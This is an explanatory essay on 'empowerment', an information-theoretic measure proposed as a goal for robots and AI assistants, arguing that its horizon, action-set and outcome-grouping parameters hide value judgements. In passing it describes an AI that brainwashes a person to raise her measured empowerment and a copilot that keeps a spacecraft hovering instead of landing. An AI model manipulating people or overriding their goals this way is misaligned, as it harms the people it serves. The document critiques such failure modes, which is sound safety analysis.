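# Hidden value choices in the parameters of human-empowerment measures

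## What empowerment measures and what has to be set first

Empowerment measures how much the actions of an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a person, could influence what happens to it next. The measure comes from information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much of a message gets through a noisy line, and is expressed in bits. A woman in a locked cell has little empowerment because almost anything she does leaves her in the same few square metres an hour later. Unlocking the door increases her empowerment, even if she never walks through it.

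Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for artificial creatures. Researchers have since suggested it as a goal for machines that work with people. On this view, a robot could help a person by keeping her empowerment high, without first learning what she wants. But before anyone can compute a person's empowerment, they have to choose how far ahead to look, which actions to count as available to her, and which states of the world to treat as different outcomes. Some of these seemingly technical choices may also be judgements about what matters in a person's life.

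### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. Before a fair coin lands, an observer is uncertain by 1 bit; before a fair draw from four cards, by 2 bits. A coin that comes up heads nine times in ten carries only about 0.47 bits, because the observer can guess heads and usually be right. For an outcome X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the formula is

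H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after the observer has seen something else, Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average amount that seeing Y tells the observer about X. It comes out the same in both directions, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, set out:

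I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

A lamp has an "on" button and an "off" button. Someone in the next room sees only the light under the door and tries to work out which button the owner pressed. If the lamp works and the owner presses each button half the time, the light carries 1 bit of information about the press. If the owner of the same lamp presses "on" nine times in ten, the light carries 0.47 bits, because there was less to find out.

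Channel capacity takes the habits out. Hold fixed the rule that links input to output, p(y|x), try every possible way of choosing the inputs, and keep the largest mutual information that results:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

The working lamp has a capacity of 1 bit whatever its owner usually does. A faulty lamp that does the opposite of the button one time in ten has a capacity of about 0.53 bits. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) identifies two things that raise capacity, the variety of outcomes and their controllability. In the formula, variety corresponds to a large H(Y) and controllability to a small H(Y|X). A roulette wheel has many possible outcomes, but the player can't control them, so the capacity from the player's wishes to the ball's final position is zero.

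### The 2005 definition

*Empowerment* (2005), by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, objects that engineers have to design and tweak a new utility function, a rule for scoring which situations an artificial agent should prefer, for each task. The paper looks instead for what many natural goals have in common. Bacteria seek sugar, chimpanzees seek status and people seek money, and each of these lets its owner do more. Players of the board game Othello made a similar breakthrough when they learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Counting moves is too crude in general because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. The paper therefore uses channel capacity, which accounts for both.

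The construction goes like this. At time t the agent picks a sequence of n actions. The world takes its course. At time t + n the agent reads its sensors. The action sequence is the message, the final sensor reading is what arrives, and everything in between is the line, including the agent's own body. The n-step empowerment of the agent's situation is the capacity of that line:

E = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

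Empowerment is zero when nothing the agent can do changes what it will sense. It is a maximum over every way of choosing action sequences, so it depends on what the agent could do, not on what it will do.

In a world without chance the formula becomes much simpler. Each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome, so an observer who knows the sequence has no uncertainty left about the outcome. H(S|A) is then zero, and the mutual information equals H(S). Entropy is largest when all possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by setting aside one sequence for each reachable outcome and choosing among those sequences at random. What remains is a count:

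E = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach in n steps)

Salge and colleagues give a simple example of an agent that can move up, down, left or right on an endless grid. The agent can reach four cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. There are 16 possible two-step sequences, but some end in the same cell. Up-then-left and left-then-up do, for example, and four sequences lead back to the start. The 16 sequences reach only nine different cells, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

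The experiments in the 2005 paper used a similar grid, with a signal source at the centre. The agent's sensor sampled some of the surrounding cells and reported which had the strongest signal. In the first experiment, an evolutionary search looked for the sensor that gave the highest four-step empowerment to an agent that could stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. Such an agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, so a sensor that reported exact position would give log₂ 41, about 5.36 bits. The search allowed sensors with at most 20 states, and the best sensor for an agent starting at the source gave 4.322 bits, which is log₂ 20, so the limit came entirely from the sensor.

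The second experiment fixed a 16-state sensor and searched for the best set of actions, with each action moving the agent at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. An agent at the source reached the sensor's full 4 bits, while one twenty cells away both horizontally and vertically reached 2.807 (log₂ 7). When Klyubin and colleagues let the agent jump farther in a single action, it reached 4 bits from all six starting places they tried. The source's advantage of more than a bit had therefore depended on how far one action could move the agent. This sensitivity suited their purpose, which was to show that sensors and actions adapt to a place, but it is less clearly desirable when the measure is used to judge which of two people is better off.

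They also claimed that nobody has to "externally assign meaning to the states of sensors and actuators" before computing empowerment. They considered this the measure's greatest power, and later authors have relied on the claim. Under this scheme, an agent in permanent darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes keeps both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they are useful.

Yet the same paper raises the difficulty of deciding when two actions have different results. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page counts, but a different result if the feeling of the moving hand counts too. The paper's answer is to count only differences the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any consequence, the firing adds nothing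 to the patient's empowerment. This is a decent answer for a creature with sensors that evolved over millions of years, and the programmer doesn't have to choose anything. It works less well when a machine does the calculation on behalf of someone else, because then somebody has to write down what that person perceives.

### From a robot's own motive to a way of helping people

That is the step Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, took. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm humans or let them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, with each law giving way to the ones before it. Salge and Polani accept the sentiment and doubt the wording. Robots perceive the world very differently from people and have no reliable grasp of a word like "harm", and even lawyers argue over what it covers. So they replaced each law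 with a channel capacity:

- from the robot's actions to the robot's sensors, as a stand-in for self-preservation
- from the human's actions to the human's sensors, as a stand-in for protecting the human
- from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, which keeps the robot within the human's reach and so stands in, loosely, for obedience

Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) described the approach as bottom-up, in contrast to top-down philosophical definitions of how machines should behave.

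A robot that maximises human empowerment predicts the state each of its possible actions would lead to, computes how empowered the human would be there, and takes the action that leaves the human most empowered. The calculation counts the actions the human could take, whether or not they would take them. Salge and Polani illustrate this with a single agent near a cliff. The agent may like being where it could jump off, but it won't jump, because lying at the bottom with broken legs would leave it few options.

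In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way through a room. The robot can stand in the beam unharmed and block it. Salge and Polani computed the person's empowerment for every position the robot might take. It was highest where the robot blocked the beam and let the person through, and low where the robot stood right beside the person and got in the way. Where the robot was too far away to affect the person, its exact position made no difference. The robot does something that looks considerate without being told that the person wants to cross the room, or having any model of anyone's wishes. This is a proof of principle in a simple two-dimensional world, and Salge and Polani say they don't claim to give a complete account of ethical robot behaviour.

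The most ambitious version of the idea is Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal debate about AI safety. It builds on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek much the same means, such as wealth, health, knowledge and influence. If nearly everyone's long-term goals depend on empowerment, an AI can serve those goals without knowing them. Cannell therefore argues that safe AI "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values" and only has to empower us. As evidence he reports an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an artificial assistant in a grid world had no information about another agent's goal, yet opened a door for that agent and, given a long enough planning horizon, moved out of its way.

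The measure's appeal is that it is supposed to build in few value judgments, or at least fewer than a list of rules or a model of human preferences. This claim has some merit, because the formula contains no term for what anyone wants and applies unchanged to a bacterium and a person.

Some early readers of Cannell's essay objected to the formula itself. One commenter described an AI that spends Monday gathering resources and hands them to a person on Tuesday, and another that spends Monday brainwashing the person so that from Tuesday on she gathers resources better herself. He could not see how the formula would distinguish the good case from the bad one, and thought the time bounds were part of the problem. He also wanted people to write the formula down in advance instead of trusting an AI to learn the concept. Another reader warned that maximising human empowerment would very likely turn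 out badly unless the details of the formulation were chosen with great care. Cannell largely agreed, though with less confidence, and called his essay a rough sketch. Neither side worked through a numerical example, so the warning is more a reasonable suspicion than a result.

### The settings

The main things a programmer has to set before a person's empowerment has a value are n, A and S in the 2005 formula.

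The horizon is the number of steps ahead at which effects count, together with any weights on nearer and later steps. Salge and Polani call it "the central free parameter". A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or catch someone at the edge of a pit. It would need a vastly longer horizon to account for environmental laws, which they describe as restrictions today that can prevent damage in thirty years.

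The action set is the list of actions the calculation treats as open to the person, and it is easy to make too broad. Cannell points out that some strings of characters, short enough for anyone to type, would give the typist control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. If the action set includes every possible string, the calculation treats that money as the person's in the same sense as the money in their bank account. The programmer also has to specify whether the person commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance or can react along the way. Salge and colleagues assume advance commitment because it makes the computation drastically simpler. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) let each action depend on everything that has happened so far. Their version never gives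 a lower score than the older one, and it can give a higher score even when the person's circumstances are the same.

The grouping of states is the rule that determines which states of the world count as the same outcome. In the 2005 paper, two states are the same outcome if they produce the same sensor reading. The original definition considers only where a person ends up, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole path she takes. On the endless grid, two steps lead to 9 different endpoints along 16 different paths, so counting paths instead of endpoints raises the same agent's empowerment in the same cell from 3.17 bits to 4. Another choice is whether to count what the person senses or the actual state of the world. Cannell notes that if sensations count, a person can easily get high empowerment from a mirror, since every gesture in front of it changes what she sees. He would count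 states of the world instead.

Salge and Polani describe the choice of sensors as a less obvious parameter, and say that it amounts to "assigning which distinctions between states of the world should be considered relevant". If a robot's model of a person includes only her position, the robot will protect her freedom of movement. If the model also includes her eyesight, the robot may protect her access to different views as well. For a robot's own sensors, they suggest keeping those tied to "capabilities worth preserving", and they add that the choice of human sensors will make a big difference to which human capacities a robot protects. Deciding which capabilities are worth preserving requires an outside judgement of value, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

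Other things sit inside the channel as well. When a person acts, the result usually depends on what the machine beside her does, so the calculation has to assume some behaviour for it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write this out. If h is the human's action, r the robot's, and π(r|s) the probability that the robot does r in state s, then the chance that the human's action leads to a new state s′ is

p(s′|s,h) = Σ π(r|s) P(s′|s,h,r)

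with the sum running over everything the robot might do. The woman in the cell has one level of empowerment if the robotic guard opens the door when she knocks and another if it doesn't, although the cell, the door and the woman are the same.

The measure also depends on how other people are assumed to behave. Salge and Polani show this for a robot's own empowerment. They placed the robot near a human whose approach switches it off, and computed its empowerment across the room under two different guesses about where the human would walk next. The two maps differ near the human, though only the guess had changed. They also describe a computer game in which an empowerment-driven companion avoided standing in line with the player, because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the arrow that would kill it. The designers fixed this by having the model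 assume that the player would not take an action that killed the companion. This assumption of trust is plausible for a friend, though it is an odd input to a measure of influence.

The score also depends on what the agent knows. On the grid, Salge and colleagues give the agent 2 bits if it knows where it is and 0 bits if it has no idea, because it then can't predict what it will sense. A poor model lowers the score just as real randomness does, so a robot that understands little of what a person can do will rate her as having little power. The many possible variations on the original definition, which Kiefer mentions in a footnote, are all called empowerment.

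### An argument that the settings carry values

None of this yet shows that values have crept in. Every measurement requires some choices, and most of them are harmless. The suspicion becomes something one can check when it takes the form of an argument:

1. Several settings are defensible, meaning that no fact about the world and no requirement of consistency rules them out.
2. Some of these settings rank outcomes differently.
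3. Only a view of what matters can justify choosing among those.
4. So the choice encodes a value judgement.

Under the first premise, facts still rule out many parameter choices. An action set that lets the prisoner walk through the wall is false, and so is a model of a blind man that includes sight. But facts don't seem to give a reason to look one hour ahead rather than one year, or to include or leave out the feeling in the reader's hand, even though that feeling is real.

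We can start on the second premise with a single case, taken from the page-turning question. Ann is on the first page of a book and has both hands free. She can turn the page with her left hand, her right hand or both, or leave it alone. Ben is in the middle of his book and has one arm in a cast. He can turn a page forward, turn one back, or leave the book alone. Each action has a predictable result, so a reader's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes they can reach.

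| What counts as a different outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Which page is visible | 2 outcomes, 1 bit | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits |
| Which page is visible and which hands moved | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits |

Ben ranks higher under the first rule and Ann under the second. This is a ranking reversal, in which a change of setting puts a different situation ahead. This trivial example shows only that reversals exist. The argument is weaker if they hardly ever occur in cases people care about.

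The third premise is the most open to attack, because people adopt settings for many reasons unrelated to what matters in life. Some follow convention. Some papers give empowerment in bits and others in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and no one takes this as a difference in values. Other settings reflect limited computing power. An agent with four possible moves has about a million action sequences over ten steps and about a trillion over twenty, so a programmer may stop at ten because a longer horizon would take too much computation. On this objection, a setting is an engineering decision that somebody had to make, and reading a moral view into it is over-interpretation.

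The comparison with units fails because changing how states are grouped can change who scores higher. Converting bits to nats multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but a change in the grouping moved Ann past Ben. Conventions such as driving on the right are harmless because either rule works equally well if everyone follows it, and nobody in particular loses by the choice. If a machine has time to help only one of the two readers, the grouping determines which one loses, whether it was chosen carefully or left at a default.

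Saving computation is a better reason than convention, but it only explains why the programmer stopped at ten steps. It doesn't show that what happens to the person at step eleven matters less, yet a machine that acts on the ten-step score will ignore step eleven entirely. Often the amount of computation doesn't decide between the candidates anyway. The two rules in the table, for example, require equally little computation.

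A defender of the objection can fairly reply that a coin toss also determines who gets help but reflects no opinion about anyone. That seems right, and it limits what the fourth step can mean. A programmer who accepts a default has not judged that pages matter more than hands, so it would be unfair to accuse her of that. But her machine will act as if someone had made that judgement, and if Ann asks why Ben came first, "it was the default" explains what happened without giving her a reason to accept it. In this weaker sense, the choice encodes a value judgement whether or not anybody made one. Philosophers who try to measure freedom disagree over a closely related question, whether options can be counted without judging their worth. Some researchers now count attainable goals instead of states, but then someone has to list the goals instead of grouping the states. Asking Ann and Ben which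 differences matter to them would provide a good reason for a setting, but the appeal of empowerment was that a machine could help people without finding out what they want.

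## The time horizon

Changing the rule for telling outcomes apart moved Ann ahead of Ben. Changing the time horizon can also reverse a ranking, and such cases are more familiar because people often give up options now to have more later, or the other way round.

### Steps, cut-offs and discounts

The n in the 2005 formula is a number of steps, so someone also has to decide how long a step lasts. Ten steps could cover ten seconds or ten years. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) uses separate symbols for the number of steps, T, and the length of each step, Δt, so a sequence that starts at time t ends at t + T·Δt.

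The length of a step also determines how often a person can choose. Suppose a woman has two possible actions per step, and we measure her empowerment over the next hour. If a step lasts an hour, she makes one choice and her empowerment can't exceed 1 bit. If a step lasts a minute, she makes sixty choices and the limit is 60 bits. Empowerment is usually far below the limit, but a measure with long steps leaves out whatever she could achieve by changing course quickly.

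The original definition ignores everything after step n, and it counts earlier events only if they still have an effect at that step. If n is 24 months, a savings bond that pays out in month 25 adds nothing to its owner's score.

Discounting replaces this sharp cut-off with a gradual decline. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, compute empowerment separately for each horizon and add up the results, with less weight on longer horizons:

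E_λ = E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + …

Here Eₙ is n-step empowerment and λ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, each step counts half as much as the one before.

A discount factor corresponds to a length of time only once the step length is set. In reinforcement learning, where machines learn by trial and error from rewards, a common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − λ) steps for a discount factor λ, which is 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) fixes the horizon in physical time first and derives the factor from it. In one set-up, a horizon of 100 time units and steps of 10 units give a factor of 0.9. With steps of 1 unit, the same horizon would have required a factor of 0.99.

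### A reversal at step three

In situation A, a person has a dial with eight positions and can turn it to any of them in one step, so she can reach eight outcomes at every horizon. In situation B, she adds either an X or an O to a row of letters at each step, so she can produce any of 2ⁿ rows in n steps. Both situations are deterministic, so her empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes she can reach.

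| Horizon in steps | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 4 | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| 10 | 3 bits | 10 bits |

A leads before step 3, the two tie at step 3, and B leads from then on.

Training follows the same pattern as B. Suppose a machine that plans a nurse's evenings can leave them free or fill them with a two-year course that would qualify her for more jobs. Free evenings let her do more over the next six months, but the course lets her do more over ten years. Saving works similarly. Money in a current account can buy things this month, while money in a five-year bond buys nothing until the bond matures and then buys more.

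Addictive drugs show the opposite pattern. A stimulant may let a student do more tonight, while dependence leaves her able to do less in ten years. A machine with a one-day horizon could favour her taking it, whereas one with a ten-year horizon would try to stop her. Oddly, neither machine would object to a supply of the drug in her cupboard. Her score falls only once she is dependent, and until then the supply doesn't lower it at any horizon because she could leave the drug alone.

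All these cases depend heavily on facts, such as how many jobs the course opens up or how addictive the drug is. But two people who agree on all the facts about a course can still disagree about whether it is worth giving up two years of evenings.

### Very long horizons

Looking as far ahead as possible doesn't avoid the choice of time horizon in a world where people can get from any state to any other. Once n is large enough that every state is reachable from every other in exactly n steps, every situation offers the same set of outcomes. In a world without chance, all situations then score the same, so the measure can't be used to tell a good one from a bad one. Schneider and colleagues mapped this in a grid world where the agent could step in four directions or wait. Scores differ between cells in the maps for 1, 3 and 5 steps, but the 32-step map is mostly uniform.

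When a measure counts the states an agent can reach in exactly n steps, whether n is odd or even can change which starting states score higher. Suppose an agent must move to an adjacent square at every step on a three-by-three board coloured like a chessboard, with black corners and a black centre. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, and from step 3 onwards it can reach every square of the colour it must be on. At n = 3, an agent that started in a corner can reach the four white squares (2 bits), while one that started on a white square can reach the five black squares (2.32 bits). The scores swap at n = 4 and again at every later step. If the agent may wait, the effect disappears and every starting square scores log₂ 9 bits from n = 4 onwards. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole paths, so their scores can keep growing with the horizon.

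At long horizons, irreversible events dominate the ranking. Suppose a healthy woman can eventually reach 1,024 states, and a permanent injury would cut this to 512. Her long-horizon score would fall from 10 bits to 9. If she instead spends five years in prison and comes out with all her options intact, her score stays at 10 bits, because a long enough horizon extends well past her release. If she dies, it falls to zero. A machine that maximised this score would try hard to prevent death and permanent injury, but would gain nothing by getting her out of prison a year early.

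Protecting people from irreversible harm is a large part of what anyone would want from such a machine, but the same calculation also counts a commitment as a loss. Someone who can still take either of two paths, each leading to 512 states that the other rules out, has 10 bits of empowerment. Once she takes one path, she has 9. Having a child or taking religious vows could therefore lower her empowerment as much as the injury did, and a machine with a long horizon would rate staying undecided above either choice.

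Facts do put an upper limit on the horizon. If every step carries at least some fixed risk of death, a person will almost certainly be dead after enough steps, whatever she does, so her influence over her own experience approaches zero as the horizon grows. A horizon of three hundred years is therefore useless for measuring one person's control over her own life, but any horizon from a second to several decades is still possible.

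### Plans fixed in advance and plans adjusted on the way

The longer the horizon, the more it matters whether a person can change her plan along the way. A plan fixed in advance is open-loop, and one that responds to events is closed-loop. Suppose two ferries leave a harbour each morning, one for an island and one for the mainland, and a coin toss, posted on a board at the harbour, decides which ferry uses which pier. A passenger who has to choose her pier the night before has 0 bits of influence over her destination, because each pier is equally likely to have either ferry. A passenger who can read the board before choosing has 1 bit.

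The 2005 definition is open-loop, and so is much of the later work. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) use a simulated windy bridge to show what can go wrong. The bridge is three steps long and connects a narrow strip of land on the left to open space on the right, over water in which the agent dies. The wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop scores fall as the agent moves onto the bridge and only rise again past the middle, because many of the fixed plans end in the water. An agent that follows rising scores therefore stays on the left. Closed-loop scores, which allow for the agent correcting for the wind as it goes, rise all the way across. The two scores are identical without wind and move further apart as the wind gets stronger.

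*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid world in which the open-loop and closed-loop scores rank the centre and a corridor in the top-left corner in opposite orders. For an agent in the centre that follows a fixed plan, the risk of being reset grows quickly with the plan's length, so the open-loop score is highest in the corridor. The closed-loop score grows with the square of the number of steps, and agents that follow it prefer the centre.

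Unlike the choice between a month and a decade, the choice between open-loop and closed-loop scores usually has a factual answer. People adjust their actions to what they see as they go, so an open-loop score misdescribes most of what they do. It would be accurate for someone who has already posted a ballot and can no longer change it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) also treats the closed-loop view as the appropriate starting point, because it is more general.

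It is less clear which closed-loop formula to use. Tiomkin and colleagues define process empowerment as

E = max I(S_final ; S_between, A)

where A is the actions, S_between is everything the agent senses on the way, and the maximum runs over every rule for choosing each action in the light of what has happened so far. Because S_between sits beside the actions in the formula, the measure can credit a person with luck. Suppose the wind blows her to one of two banks with equal probability on the first step, and she stays there whatever she does. Her position after one step then predicts her final position perfectly, so her process empowerment is 1 bit although she controlled nothing. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of intermediate observations and noise, and they chose it partly because a variant of a standard algorithm can compute it. The measure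 that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use counts only what her actions add at each step to what earlier states already predict. It gives zero on the riverbank and 1 bit at the harbour.

### Training an assistant with a one-step horizon

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) went to the opposite extreme and trained language models as coding assistants with a horizon of a single step. Existing assistants often start out helpful, then suggest large blocks of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

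They start from effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and future states, computed from how she actually behaves and not from the best possible input. They set its discount factor to zero. Let x be the next token the programmer writes (a word or part of a word), c the code so far and f the future text. Then

I(x; f | c) = H(x | c) − H(x | f, c) ≤ H(x | c)

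The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. Uncertainty about her next token is therefore an upper bound on her one-step empowerment. The true uncertainty is unknown, so Ellis and colleagues estimate it from a single sample as −log p, where p is the probability a language model assigns to the token she wrote.

Predictable text gets a low score, meaning that a programmer gains little by writing it herself. The training method picks a random point in an existing program and finds the longest continuation for which −log₂ p, now computed over the whole continuation, stays below a threshold η. The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop.

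With a horizon of one step, f is the code one token later. That code contains x, so H(x | f, c) is zero and empowerment equals the unpredictability of the next token. An arbitrary variable name then counts as much as the choice of an algorithm if both are equally hard to predict. The two choices differ in how they affect the program afterwards, but a discount factor of zero leaves those effects out.

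The assistants still did well in the experiments. Ellis and colleagues trained them on 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution written by a language model, and tested them on 554 competition problems with a language model acting as the programmer. As the programmer, Gemma-3-27B solved 17.6% of the problems with the trained version of a small Llama assistant and 7.0% with the best alternative version. The larger Llama-3.3-70B solved 28.2% and 17.0%. In the second test, the programmer accepted 32% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 54% from an untrained one limited to ten tokens, so a high acceptance rate didn't mean better programs.

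Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, the trained one and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens.

| Result | Trained for empowerment | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it (p = 0.015) | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant (p = 0.240) | 61% | 39% |
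| Suggestions accepted (p = 0.0002) | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion (p = 0.0118) | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

This is decent evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It is weaker evidence for empowerment itself, because the trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, and a simpler way of achieving that might have pleased people just as much. The training needed no human feedback, but Ellis and colleagues used feedback to choose the threshold η for the study. In the simulations η was 0.32, so the assistant stopped before the probability of the whole continuation fell below about 80%. For the study they used η = 4, which lets the probability fall to about 6%, because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it.

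None of the experiments compared the one-step version with a longer horizon, and fifteen minutes is too short to show what happens to a programmer over a year. Writing routine code gives an expert little influence, but it may be how a beginner learns to write non-routine code. An assistant with a one-step horizon would write the routine code for both, while one with a longer horizon might leave it to the beginner.

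### Cannell's concession

Cannell's claim that empowerment is almost all we need also depends on the horizon. In the discussion of his essay, one commenter objected that people don't always want to be as empowered as possible. Tourists board a submarine and protesters let others tie them to a tree, because people sometimes want to commit to a decision even if it leaves them fewer options. Cannell conceded that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want. A machine that maximised empowerment alone would never let its owner spend $100 on a good meal. He said this is why the essay's title includes the word "almost".

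Cannell starts with a person whose preferences are a discounted sum of how good each future moment is. As her discount factor approaches 1, her best plan looks more like gathering power first, whatever she wants it for, but the two match exactly only in the limit. At any lower discount factor, she also wants some specific things soon, and empowerment doesn't capture those. Cannell thinks these short-term wants are easier to learn by other methods, which is plausible for meals. But a machine would still have to learn some of what people want, and someone would have to decide where the short term ends. The commenter warned that if the cut-off is too short, the machine is short-sighted, and if it is too long, the machine makes people hoard money and never spend it.

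They also disagreed about an experiment by Du and colleagues, in which an artificial copilot helped people land a spacecraft in a game. When the copilot gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, it kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land. The commenter took this as proof that human empowerment is unsafe to maximise. Cannell blamed the short horizon, arguing that a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land the craft before it ran out of fuel and crashed. His explanation seems right for the spacecraft, but it supports the commenter's wider point that the result depends on the settings.

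Cannell also suggested that discounting comes from uncertainty about the future, so better foresight should bring discount factors closer to 1. If so, facts would determine the discount factor and no one would need to choose it. But uncertainty already lowers channel capacity, so discounting for it too would count it twice. A discount factor on top of channel capacity therefore needs some other justification.

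### The precedent in climate economics

Economists have already had this argument about climate change, where the costs of cutting emissions come now and most of the benefits come much later. They usually write the annual discount rate as

r = δ + θg

where g is the growth rate of consumption and θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The remaining term, δ, is pure time preference: it reduces the weight of people's welfare only because they live later.

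The Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government, set δ at 0.1% a year. Stern argued that the only good reason to give future people less weight was the small chance that humanity would die out. William Nordhaus, an economist who had built one of the main climate-economy models, used 1.5%, chosen together with θ so that his model matched the returns people get on investments. Over a century, δ alone reduces the weight of a person's welfare to about 0.90 at Stern's rate and 0.23 at Nordhaus's. Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured a policy that started gently and tightened over time. They also disagreed about θ, and Nordhaus argued that discounting explained most of the difference between their conclusions.

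Climate measurements could not have settled the value of δ. Nordhaus tried to settle it with evidence from markets, and the usual reply is that investors' behaviour shows how living people trade off their own money, not how much the welfare of the unborn should count. This reply is weaker for empowerment, where the future in question is largely the person's own. How she saves and what she studies are good evidence of how much her later options matter to her, but a machine that relied on this evidence would be learning her preferences. The parallel is also imperfect because δ applies to welfare and λ to influence. Still, both parameters look technical, and people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions by setting them differently.

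### Averaging over horizons

Schneider and colleagues use a discounted sum over all horizons to avoid choosing a single horizon n. This works for their purpose of preparing artificial agents for later tasks in a grid world. They found that horizons that were too short or too long made the preparation less useful, but changing the discount factor λ made little difference, so they fixed it at 0.95. However, they were measuring how fast agents learned to reach goal cells. Their result doesn't show that λ has little effect on which of two people scores as more empowered.

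In the example of the dial and the row of letters, the discount factor λ affects which option scores higher. Summed over all horizons, A scores 3/(1 − λ) and B scores 1/(1 − λ)², so B leads whenever λ is greater than 2/3. At λ = 0.5, A leads by 6 to 4, and at λ = 0.9, B leads by 100 to 30. If we instead give horizons 1 to N equal weight and average over them, A scores 3 and B scores (N + 1)/2. A leads when N is below 5 and B leads when N is above 5, so someone still has to choose N. Measures that count attainable goals can also include a discount factor.

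The lead can also change more than once as the horizon lengthens. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example that uses rewards instead of empowerment. An agent chooses between a left and a right branch, and it goes left if the discount factor is very low or very high and right if the factor is in between. A discount factor chosen as a compromise can therefore lead to an option that neither a short-sighted nor a far-sighted agent would choose.

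The best candidate for neutral weights is probably the chance that the person will still be alive at each step, provided the model of the world doesn't already include the risk of death. Insurers publish tables of these chances, so no one would have to invent them. But weighting by survival alone counts an option at eighty as much as an option at thirty, as long as the person lives to have it. That view is reasonable, and Stern took a similar one of generations, but someone who would rather travel while she is still physically able doesn't share it.

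## The actions attributed to people

An empowerment calculation needs a list of the actions a person can take. An eighty-year-old might be physically able to take a trip but stay at home because she is afraid to go alone or nobody has told her about the cheap train. Whoever draws up the list has to decide whether physical ability is enough to include the trip.

### What "can" means

Suppose a small town has eight places to spend an afternoon, including home. One is an old quarry that is illegal to enter. Dana uses a wheelchair and can get to four places by herself. The other four, including the quarry, have steps or rough ground, so she needs help to reach them. Elena could walk to all eight, but her former partner has threatened to hurt her if she goes anywhere except her home or the library, and she can't bring herself to risk it. Tom moved in last week and knows about only three of the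 places, none of them the quarry.

All three end up wherever they set out for, so one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of places that count.

| Which places count | Dana | Elena | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable without help | 4 places, 2 bits | 8 places, 3 bits | 8 places, 3 bits |
| Reachable without help and legal | 3 places, 1.58 bits if the quarry were one of her four; it isn't, so 4 places, 2 bits | 7 places, 2.81 bits | 7 places, 2.81 bits |
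| Reachable without help and known to the person | 4 places, 2 bits | 8 places, 3 bits | 3 places, 1.58 bits |
| Reachable without help and not too frightening | 4 places, 2 bits | 2 places, 1 bit | 8 places, 3 bits |
| Reachable with help | 8 places, 3 bits | 8 places, 3 bits | 8 places, 3 bits |

A machine that helps whoever scores lowest would choose Dana if it counted everything people can reach without help, Tom if it counted only what they know about, and Elena if it left out what they are too afraid to do. If it counted places people can reach with help, all three would tie. The choice also affects how the machine helps. Telling Tom about the swimming pool raises his score only if places he didn't know about were excluded, and building Dana a ramp raises hers only if places she needed help to reach were excluded.

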